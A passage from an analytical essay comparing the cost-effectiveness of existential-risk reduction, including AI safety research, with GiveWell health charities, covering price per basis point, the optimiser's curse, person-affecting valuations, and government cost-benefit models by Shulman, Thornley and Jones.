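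Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ten ways to judge projects, from randomised trials, which he considers impossible here, to expert intuition, which he would use in moderation. He recommends estimating intermediate results and setting thresholds. To set a threshold for AI, he estimated what the whole field of AI safety research has cost and achieved so far. He guessed that its researchers have lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, that they number 300 to 10,000, that they have spent an average of 3 to 7 years in the field, and that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year. His estimate comes to $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

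The upper end of Sempere's guess about past risk reduction is 200 times the lower end, a wider range than for any other input. Sempere set the upper end by ruling out reductions of 5 percent or more as too high. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the true reduction could be larger and the field smaller, either of which would lower the estimated cost of reducing risk.

Sempere's median price per basis point is about $27 million, but his mean is $94 billion, because the research achieves almost nothing in some of his simulations and the price in those cases is enormous. The right guide for a donor with a fixed budget is the amount spent divided by the expected risk reduction, not the mean price. Suppose $10 million is equally likely to buy one basis point or a thousandth of one. The possible prices are $10 million and $10 billion per basis point, which average about $5 billion,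 but the grant removes about half a basis point in expectation, at a price of about $20 million per basis point. Calculated this way, Sempere's figures give about $7 million per basis point.

Conversions between units can also go wrong. Sempere describes default settings in a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities as a 0.6 percent reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6 percent means percentage points, the result should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

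### Effects that nobody can observe

Researchers test bed nets by comparing places that have them with places that do not. They cannot test a grant to reduce extinction risk this way, because there is only one world to observe. The donor's $100 million might lower the risk from AI from 3 percent to 2.997 percent, but if humanity survived, she still could not tell whether the grant had lowered the risk by that much, ten times as much, or not at all.

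Jeff Kaufman made this objection in a talk at a 2015 effective altruism conference, arguing that global poverty was the best cause for direct work. He quotes the talk in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022). Researchers might decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, prove theorems about those properties, and win the respect of mathematicians. Their work would seem to be going well even if they had chosen irrelevant theorems.

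Funders can measure intermediate results instead. Sempere suggests comparing people a research fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected. If the accepted group later did more and better safety research, the fellowship probably helped. The comparison would not measure whether the research made AI safer, which was Kaufman's worry. The problem is milder in some other fields. Astronomers know what fraction of large asteroids they have found, and a disease surveillance network can practise on ordinary outbreaks.

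### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A donor who picks the project with the highest estimated effect tends to pick one whose effect was overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects cost $10 million each, and each would really remove 0.1 basis points of existential risk. Evaluators estimate these effects with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 basis points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.56 basis points, so the donor will think she is paying about $18 million per basis point when she is really paying $100 million.

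She can correct for this by combining the estimate with a prior, her view of how good such projects usually are before she looks at this one. Suppose she expects true effects to average 0.1 basis points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an evaluator reports that one project would remove a full basis point. The evaluator's error has the same standard deviation as before. If both follow bell curves, the correct weight on the estimate is:

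0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1

The corrected effect is the prior average plus a tenth of the difference between the estimate and that average, or 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19 basis points. This raises the price per basis point from $10 million to about $53 million. If the error were 0.03, which good trials might achieve, the estimate would get a weight of about 0.92 and the corrected effect would be 0.93 basis points. The same correction cuts speculative estimates far more than well-tested ones, and can reverse the ranking of existential risk and health work.

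How much to lower an estimate depends on the prior. If a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest, a bell curve is the wrong prior, and using it will lower the estimates for the best projects so much that they no longer stand out.

Lowering the estimate of risk reduction also makes little difference when the assumed future is large enough. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives an example in which reducing the risk by one basis point costs the equivalent of $461 million and the future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. A dollar then saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives, and dividing that by five, or by a billion, still leaves far more than any health charity could save per dollar. The writer once accepted such conclusions but now thinks these estimates are too high, partly because analysts rarely check them against evidence or detailed models.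 A donor who shares that suspicion has to apply it to the size of the future as well as to the research.

### Grants that raise the risk

Some work may increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Sempere worries that the AI safety community drew attention to how powerful AI could become and so encouraged people to build it. He notes that members of the rationality community, a movement that took up AI risk early, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which other companies then imitated. Similarly, researchers have made flu viruses more transmissible to understand how a pandemic might start. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate that, each year, there is a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance that a laboratory accident in such research in the United States will cause a global pandemic.

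The calculation has to count possible harm as a negative number. If the donor's grant has a 70 percent chance of removing 0.3 basis points of risk and a 30 percent chance of adding 0.3, it removes 0.12 in expectation, and her cost per basis point rises from $333 million to $833 million. If help and harm were equally likely, the expected reduction would be zero.

Sempere suggests restricting grants to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work internally. He concedes that this doesn't fully resolve his worry, because any visible safety work might still attract people to AI. The harm from drawing attention to AI may also have already happened, in which case new grants would add little to it. That seems plausible now that AI is so prominent, but it doesn't apply to new dangers in biology, where describing a threat can show someone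 how to carry it out.

### Acting on weak evidence

None of these problems makes the expected benefit zero. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that doubt about a very low estimate of risk is usually a reason to raise it. Suppose a model puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million. The same reasoning doesn't raise the estimated effect of a grant, so a donor can believe that a risk is higher than the modeled estimate and still doubt that her money would reduce it.

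Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted funders to pay for more research on the risks before committing large sums on unreliable evidence. Such research can be worth its cost. Suppose a $100 million project has an even chance of removing 0.6 basis points of risk or nothing. At the donor's limit of $300 million per basis point, its expected value is $90 million, so she should refuse. If she could first learn from a $5 million study whether the project would work, she would fund it only if it did, for a net gain of $80 million half the time. After paying for the study, she would be $35 million better off on average. Real studies of extinction risk are much less conclusive, which lowers their value, but a donor who treated weak evidence as proof of no effect would never commission one.

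Kaufman came to a similar view in 2022, when he judged that this part of his 2015 argument was mostly wrong. He had looked for existential risk projects with good feedback, found none, and turned to poverty. He now thought that finding such projects had itself been a strong use of money. Others had since done that work, and he pointed to a published list of concrete biosecurity projects. He was also impressed by how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published about a year after his talk, tied AI research to experiments. After watching governments respond to the pandemic, he no longer trusted them to handle even well-understood risks.

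He still didn't tell donors to move their money from poverty to existential risk. He believed that in June 2022 the solid projects for reducing existential risk were short of people and limited in how fast they could grow, so more money would have added little. But he advised people choosing a career that, depending on personal fit, they would probably do more good working on existential risk than on global poverty.

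## Comparing cost per life when only people alive now count

Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so even a donor who gives no weight to future generations has a reason to prevent it. She can compare preventing extinction with buying bed nets by working out what each costs per life saved, starting with the health programmes.

### What it costs to save a life today

GiveWell (2021, updated 2025) estimates the cost per life saved for each of the four programmes it recommends as top charities, averaged over its grants from 2022 to 2024 and rounded up to the nearest $500.

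| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs far more than a bed net because most children who receive a net would have survived without it. In *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*, GiveWell (2024) calculates the effect of a $3,000 gift for malaria medicine in Nigeria. A monthly course costs $1.37 and the average child takes 4.4 courses in a season, so the gift covers nearly 500 children. Without the medicine, about 2.9 of them would die of malaria that season. GiveWell estimates that the medicine prevents 46 percent of these deaths, or about 1.3. It then lowers this estimate to about one, mainly because the gift may replace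 money that other funders would have spent.

The 46 percent figure is based on trials. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for malaria medicine and nets as exceptionally strong because many good studies agree. It gives vaccination incentives the same rating based on a single high-quality study, while the results for vitamin A vary more between studies. GiveWell also has to judge whether a programme will work as well in practice as it did in the trials.

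GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures extremely rough and warns readers not to take them literally. The cost of saving a life also varies from place to place. In March 2024, GiveWell funded malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. For vitamin A, its chief executive gave a range of $1,000 to $8,500 on a GiveWell podcast.

GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* examines another possible error, counting the same life more than once. The models treat the children a programme saves each year as different children, but it might save the same frail child several times. GiveWell concluded that this probably inflates its estimates by about 10 percent, though by 80 percent in the worst case.

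A new donor should also expect to pay more than the past average, because in 2026 GiveWell lowered its funding bar from 8 to 6 times a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people. The benchmark produces about 0.003 units of value per dollar, where one unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) assigns 127 units to preventing the death of a child aged one to four. A grant at the new bar produces 0.018 units per dollar, so it takes about $7,100 to do as much good as saving one young child. GiveWell (2026) notes that most of the programmes it funds are well above the bar.

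Overall spending figures suggest a cost per life in between. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* estimates that $427 million of funding will save about 86,000 lives. That is roughly $5,000 per life, including money that went to programmes with other aims.

### The break-even price of a basis point

The donor can now calculate the price at which preventing extinction saves present lives as cheaply as a health charity does:

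break-even price per basis point = 0.0001 × people alive × cost of saving a life elsewhere

At $4,500 per life, which is close to the average of GiveWell's four programmes, the break-even price is 0.0001 × 8.2 billion × $4,500, or about $3.7 billion. At $3,500 per life it is $2.9 billion, and at $5,500 it is $4.5 billion. Khorton's estimate of $3.5 billion in the 2021 price discussion came from the same formula with slightly different inputs.

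One basis point of extinction risk amounts to 820,000 expected deaths. Dividing the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point by that number gives the cost per expected life saved.

| Price of a basis point | Cost per expected life saved | Compared with $4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $122 | 37 times cheaper |
| $1 billion | $1,220 | 3.7 times cheaper |
| $10 billion | $12,200 | 2.7 times dearer |
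| $40 billion | $48,800 | 11 times dearer |

These figures apply only to extinction. A permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, but it might kill relatively few people, so reducing its probability by one basis point would save fewer present lives.

### Correcting for age, timing and other benefits

The table counts the death of a 60-year-old in an extinction event the same as the death of a toddler from malaria, but the average person alive today has fewer years left than a toddler. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) subtracted the world's average age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 remaining years. He called this method very naive, and it underestimates the remaining years because people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. If a child saved from malaria would live another 65 years, the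 average victim of extinction would lose half as many years as a child who dies of malaria. Counting years lost instead of deaths therefore halves the break-even price to about $1.8 billion.

GiveWell's own weights would reduce the break-even price less, to $2.5 billion. GiveWell assigns 86 units to preventing the death of a 40-year-old, about two-thirds of the value for a young child. It based these weights on staff opinions, a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and a survey of about 70 large donors, and says it remains unsatisfied with them. In early 2019, before the surveys, it assigned 85 units to preventing an adult's death and 48 to preventing a child's. With those weights, correcting for age would have raised the break-even price to about $6.5 billion.

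Many people alive today will also die of other causes before any catastrophe happens. Suppose they have between 0 and 65 years left, spread evenly, so that the average is again 32.5. In 30 years, just over half of them would still be alive, with an average of 17.5 years left. If a catastrophe happened then, the loss would average 9.4 years per person alive today, compared with 32.5 years if it happened now. If it were equally likely to come at any time in the next century, the average loss would be about 7 years. If it were certain to come within 20 years, but equally likely at any time in that period, the average loss would be about 23.5 years.

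The health programmes do more than prevent deaths. For example, a child who avoids malaria may earn more as an adult. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), 77 percent of the benefits of GiveWell's portfolio come through health and the rest through income. If the same split holds for the four programmes, and if survival accounts for all the health benefits, each dollar does about 1.3 times as much good as it does by saving lives alone. Some of the health benefits come from less illness, so the true multiple should be a little higher.

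The next table applies the corrections in turn, adjusting for age by counting remaining life-years. Each entry is the cost of doing as much good as saving one young child's life, which costs a health charity $4,500.

| Price of a basis point | Corrected for age | All corrections, risk within 20 years | All corrections, risk spread over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $244 | $440 | $1,460 |
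| $1 billion | $2,440 | $4,380 | $14,600 |
| $10 billion | $24,400 | $43,800 | $146,000 |
| $40 billion | $97,600 | $175,000 | $585,000 |
| **Break-even price** | **$1.8 billion** | **$1.0 billion** | **$310 million** |

Together, the three corrections cut the break-even price by a factor of 3.6 if the danger comes soon and by a factor of 12 if it is spread over the century. If the donor compares risk reduction with a health grant that only just meets GiveWell's bar, at $7,100, the last two break-even prices roughly double, to $2.1 billion and $630 million.

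Work on existential risk has side benefits too. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Lewis's article, one commenter argued that work against engineered pathogens would also prevent attacks that kill 100 million people or more without ending humanity. Such attacks are much more likely than extinction, so the commenter thought counting them might multiply the benefits by ten. Suppose a grant that removes one basis point of extinction risk also removes ten basis points from the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The second effect prevents another 820,000 expected deaths. If the victims' ages and the timing of the disasters are similar, the benefit to people alive today doubles, and so does the break-even price. This increase would not apply to a grant that protects only against extinction.

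### Lewis's estimate for present people

Lewis wanted to test the common assumption that reducing existential risk only matters to people who value the creation of future lives. He started with 7.6 billion people, each with 32.5 years left to live, so immediate extinction would mean losing 247 billion life-years. He assumed a 1 percent extinction risk over the century, spread evenly, or 0.01 percent per year. Borrowing from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he also assumed that $1 billion spent in a year would remove about 1 percent of that year's risk.

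With those round numbers, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a million and saves 247,000 expected life-years. Lewis's model used ranges for the inputs and gave an average risk reduction of 1.3 in a million, which saves about 330,000 life-years. He reported a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200.

Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives only about $3,000 per life-year. Lewis's figure is probably higher because he, like Sempere in his estimate for AI safety, averaged the cost per life-year across the model's simulations. For a donor with a fixed budget, $3,000 is the better guide. It is still much more than the roughly $70 per life-year it would cost to save a child for $4,500 if that child lived another 65 years.

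Lewis concluded that existential risk reduction was probably not the best value for money for someone with a person-affecting view, but was still good value. It cost more per life-year than the best global health programmes and less than rich countries pay for additional health care. One critic, quoting a figure of $9,600 per life-year, objected that this was far from highly effective by the standards of poverty charities, and Lewis replied that he had never claimed it was.

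Changing the assumed distributions changed his result by a factor of about two, and converting life-years to healthy life-years would change it by less. He thought the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it mattered much more. He chose figures towards the conservative end of what people in the field believed, and his result implies about $77 billion per basis point. At $1 billion per basis point, his population figures give about $40 per life-year, which is cheaper than GiveWell's programmes.

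Another commenter on the Forum used more optimistic assumptions and reached the opposite ranking. They assumed a one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would remove 1 percent of that risk. This comes to $125 per life, or $100 million per basis point, without adjusting for age or timing. The commenter was probably not quite that optimistic but still preferred work on AI to poverty reduction for the sake of people alive today.

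Lewis also pointed out that the importance of timing depends on which people count. His calculation covers a single year, so almost everyone alive at the start would still be alive when a catastrophe struck. A donor who counts only people alive today should value the same risk reduction less if it comes ten years from now. Another version of the person-affecting view also counts people who will exist whatever the donor does. On that version, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms its victims even though none of them is alive when someone plants it.

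Carl Shulman objected that almost any action changes which people are conceived afterwards. Counting the bomb's victims would therefore require the view to be based on how many people exist and not on particular individuals. Lewis agreed that this problem was hard to solve. If the donor does count everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe, she can drop the correction for people who die earlier. With the other two corrections, her break-even price is about $1.4 billion, assuming the population keeps its present size and age structure.

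### When each side wins

If only people alive now count, either cause can save more lives per dollar within the range of serious cost estimates. The donor's earlier estimate for AI research, based on a 3 percent risk, was $333 million per basis point. That is a third of the break-even price if the danger falls within the next 20 years, but slightly above it if the danger is spread over a century. With the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk, her price was $2.6 billion, and health spending saves more lives per dollar in both cases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates imply a price of $125 billion or more for strengthening health systems, which is far above break-even if the extinction benefit alone is counted.

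Two people who deny that future people matter can therefore still disagree about priorities. One may put AI safety ahead of malaria because she thinks the danger is near and can be reduced cheaply, while the other may fund malaria nets because she thinks the risk is small or hard to reduce. As Lewis noted, much of the disagreement here is about facts rather than population ethics.

### Strong evidence at equal expected value

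At $4,500 per life, $100 million spent on health saves about 22,000 lives. If reducing existential risk costs the uncorrected break-even price of $3.7 billion per basis point, the same sum buys roughly a 1 in 370,000 chance of saving all 8.2 billion people, which is also about 22,000 lives in expectation. Many donors would still choose the health programmes, because the other grant would almost certainly save no one.

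A donor who wants to be confident that she personally made a difference has a good reason to give to health programs. But if she cares only about what happens to people, her own part in it shouldn't matter. If she dislikes risk because she wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, she may prefer the grant to reduce extinction risk, much as people buy insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. Some people object on moral grounds to adding up tiny chances across billions of people, and they would reject the comparison altogether.

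Poor evidence also leaves more room for optimistic assumptions. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell compared their estimates for samples of each other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested services, Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 11 percent higher than GiveWell's on average. For Coefficient Giving's grants, which include more speculative policy work and research, the estimates differed by a factor of about three, with GiveWell the more sceptical. All these grants aimed to improve present lives. Estimates of how much a grant lowers extinction risk rest on even less evidence, so disagreement about them is probably larger.

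But the donor may already have lowered her speculative estimates to allow for weak evidence. If the two options still come out equal after that, favouring the health programme for its better evidence would count the same weakness twice.

Better evidence can also help her learn, and Coefficient Giving cites this kind of feedback as one reason to support GiveWell's grants. But learning leads to better grants later, so the expected value should include that benefit too.

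Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about whether well-evidenced grants deserve extra weight once estimates have been adjusted for weak evidence. Berger sees some additional value in supporting GiveWell's safer grants alongside riskier ones, even if the safer grants are slightly less cost-effective, because this spreads the organisation's money across different worldviews. His co-author on both funding announcements thinks the comparison of returns already captures the benefits. If the donor gives well-evidenced work a 20 percent bonus, she will choose a health grant that saves 1,000 lives over a speculative one that she expects, after fully adjusting for its weak evidence, to save 1,199.

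## How much a government should spend by its own cost-benefit rules

The donor compares each grant with the best other use of her money. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis instead, under which a project passes if its benefits, valued at what citizens would pay for them, exceed its costs. Several writers argue that work to reduce extinction risk passes this test even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations.

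### The value of a statistical life

Analysts put a dollar value on safety by finding out what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, then scaling that amount up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million.

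Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, as European agencies tend to do. They can also infer this from people's choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs or what households spend on smoke alarms. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty.

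A $50 million road-safety programme that would prevent ten deaths passes a cost-benefit test, because its benefits, valued at $11.8 million per death prevented, come to $118 million. It would fail if it prevented only four deaths, since the benefits would then be $47 million. Agencies also discount later benefits, at yearly rates that Shulman and Thornley put between 2 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, a death prevented ten years from now counts about half as much as one prevented today.

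The figure of $10 million per life is a rate for small risks and a poor guide to what someone would pay to avoid a large one. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's American GDP per person, and few people could pay that out of income.

### A $400 billion package against three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to American spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century from Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk stays constant, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten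 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their package would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to "less than $400 billion". About $176 billion would pay for biodefence like that in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. Another $122 billion would build and run a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. About $10 billion each would go to nuclear risk and AI.

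They assume that the whole package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, which they round down to 0.055 points:

expected American lives saved = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start and receives all the benefits ten years later. Discounted at 7 percent a year, those benefits are worth $646 billion. Each American would in effect pay about $1,200 for extra safety worth about $1,960.

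The result depends heavily on a few choices. The table uses their inputs and a cost of $400 billion.

| Cut in risk | Value placed on life | Yearly discount | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $50,000 per healthy life-year | 7% | $206 billion | $0.50 |
| 0.1 points | $100,000 per healthy life-year | 7% | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million per life, only Americans alive in 2025 | 7% | $517 billion | $1.29 |
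| 0.1 points | $7 million per life | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million per life | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million per life | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

American researchers often judge medical treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per healthy life-year. Shulman and Thornley argue that this threshold has no principled basis. They add that it dates from the mid-1990s and that updating it for inflation and growth would raise it above $100,000.

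They consider 0.5 points the better estimate of what the package would achieve, though both it and the 0.1 are judgments. They defend the lower figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. By their estimates, a cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. The larger cut seems ambitious for a package that spends about 3 percent of its money on AI, the source of more than half the risk.

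A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when some of its parts would fail on their own. With the conservative inputs, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. The $300 billion for biosecurity has to lower the risk by 0.046 percentage points, which is about 15 percent of Ord's figure for the decade's risk from engineered pandemics. The required share would be smaller if, as Shulman and Thornley expect, a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity.

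The case for the biosecurity measures is stronger, however, because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This calculation doesn't show that the measures would prevent extinction.

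### The overshoot argument and Ord's reply

Longtermists are people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Shulman and Thornley want them to argue for cost-benefit analysis in politics and give up on what the two call a strong longtermist policy. That policy rests on the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss.

They object to the premise because, if the loss is overwhelming, even a minuscule cut in existential risk justifies enormous sacrifices by people alive now. A government could, for example, pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology that carries a very small risk. It could also build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would reject such a government, so the premise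 can't guide policy in a democracy.

Shulman and Thornley think governments would lose little safety by following cost-benefit analysis instead, because the best measures already pass it and each measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads this decade, and a 10 percent chance that it destroys humanity if it does, so the existential risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. This example shows why returns might fall, but its numbers are illustrative. If some expensive measures would still remove a lot of risk, following cost-benefit analysis would sacrifice more safety than Shulman and Thornley think.

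The two policies would also rank risks differently. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent but the existential risk from it at only 0.1 percent. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a better way to save people alive now than to prevent extinction.

Some projects do almost nothing for the present generation, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for these on citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could raise that sum by persuading people. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose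 from 23 to 50 percent after a prompt to consider long-term consequences. This is weak evidence that people would pay, because respondents didn't have to give any money.

Ord rejected the charge of overshoot. Someone can think that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a state may force on its citizens, just as someone can value foreigners and compatriots equally without demanding unlimited foreign aid. Others may think extinction is especially bad because it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations, a reason that doesn't get stronger as the possible future gets larger. Ord's budget proposal was modest. The world was spending less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risk, and he wanted it to spend at least 100 times as much, perhaps reaching 1 percent of income in the longer term.

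The response to Ord was that the objection applies only to the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. Other arguments avoid overshooting, but they don't establish how much risk a government must remove per billion dollars for the spending to be worthwhile. Ord seems right that longtermism doesn't commit anyone to extreme sacrifice. But once a longtermist adds a limit on sacrifice, that limit determines the budget, and someone still has to specify it. The sums proposed so far are fairly close. The package costs $40 billion a year, or about 0.13 percent of American GDP, which is close to Ord's first target and about an eighth of his longer-term one.

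### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates an ideal budget. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. That would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

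Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount, so he builds a model.

In the model, set out in Jones's March 2025 draft, a representative person faces a single danger that arrives after ten years. Until then, the person divides an income y between consumption, c, and safety spending, x, so as to maximise:

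u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending should rise until the two sides of this first-order condition are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction the person gives up by spending one more dollar on safety. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones also writes the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

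s ÷ (1 − s) = responsiveness of risk to spending × remaining risk × value of life in years of consumption

Responsiveness is the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by 1 percent. With a responsiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side of the equation is 1.8 percent, so the person should spend a little under 2 percent of income. Jones considers these inputs low.

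For the full calculation he has to say how risk falls with spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In the baseline, the starting risk, δ₀, is 1 percent, and spending could remove at most half of it, a share called φ. A third parameter, α, sets how quickly spending removes that share. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption at $56,000 a year. He then lowers this to about 122 years, because people will have fewer years left when the danger comes and because he discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

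With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share would fall to 5.9 percent. If the person also values a future generation as large as the present one, it would rise to 29.5 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, such as a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world, and the budget with the highest expected value can differ from that average.

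### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it returns. Jones measures income so that y and u′(y) both equal 1. At zero spending, the risk formula falls at a rate of αφδ₀, so the first-order condition gives this rule for spending nothing:

αφδ₀ × βV < 1

Jones approximates α by multiplying the number of years before the danger (10) by the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), which gives 5. The other terms give the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk, about 0.6 years of income. Multiplying the two gives 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

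It drops to 0.6 if a tenth of the risk can be removed instead of half, or if spending a year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable part. It drops to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1 percent. The runs with a zero budget are therefore those where the risk is small, hard to remove, or both.

More seriously, the draft's baseline result counts ten years of spending as if it were one. Paying 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. This spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, and 0.33 percent of a life worth 122 years of consumption is about 0.4 years, so the person pays nearly four times what the extra safety is worth.

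The error comes from mixing units. In the formula for risk, x = 1 means ten years of GDP, but Jones measures the value of life in single years. Using the same unit for both makes the product in the rule for spending nothing ten times smaller, so without the approximation it falls from 4.2 to 0.42. The first dollar then returns 42 cents, and the best budget at a 1 percent risk is zero. The next table gives the solutions to Jones's equation with mixed and matching units, using his other baseline inputs.

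| Extinction risk from AI after ten years | Best share of GDP, Jones's units | Best share of GDP, all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

When all the costs are counted, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. A rough recalculation suggests that most of the simulated runs would also have a budget of zero. Someone who thinks the risk within the decade is around 10 percent, the figure Ord gives for the next century, would still have reason to support large spending.

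The main numbers have barely changed between versions. Jones's January 2025 draft and August 2025 slides both give the 15.8 percent baseline and the average of just over 8 percent, and the average also appears in Gilson's interview. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the conclusion about 1 percent of GDP but refers to risks over "the next decade or two", while the drafts referred to the next decade.

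AI safety research could still be worth funding at a 1 percent risk despite the corrected result, because Jones's baseline assumes that safety is extremely expensive. In that baseline, spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 25 basis points, which is more than $1.2 trillion per basis point. Shulman and Thornley's conservative estimate for their package is $40 billion per basis point, although it covers catastrophes that kill 5 billion people as well as extinction. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion of spending straightforward to justify. To be justified by the value of a statistical life alone, that spending would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.4 basis points, assuming the average American life is worth $7.5 million when the danger comes. Whether it could lower the risk that much is an empirical question, but Jones's curve assumes an answer.

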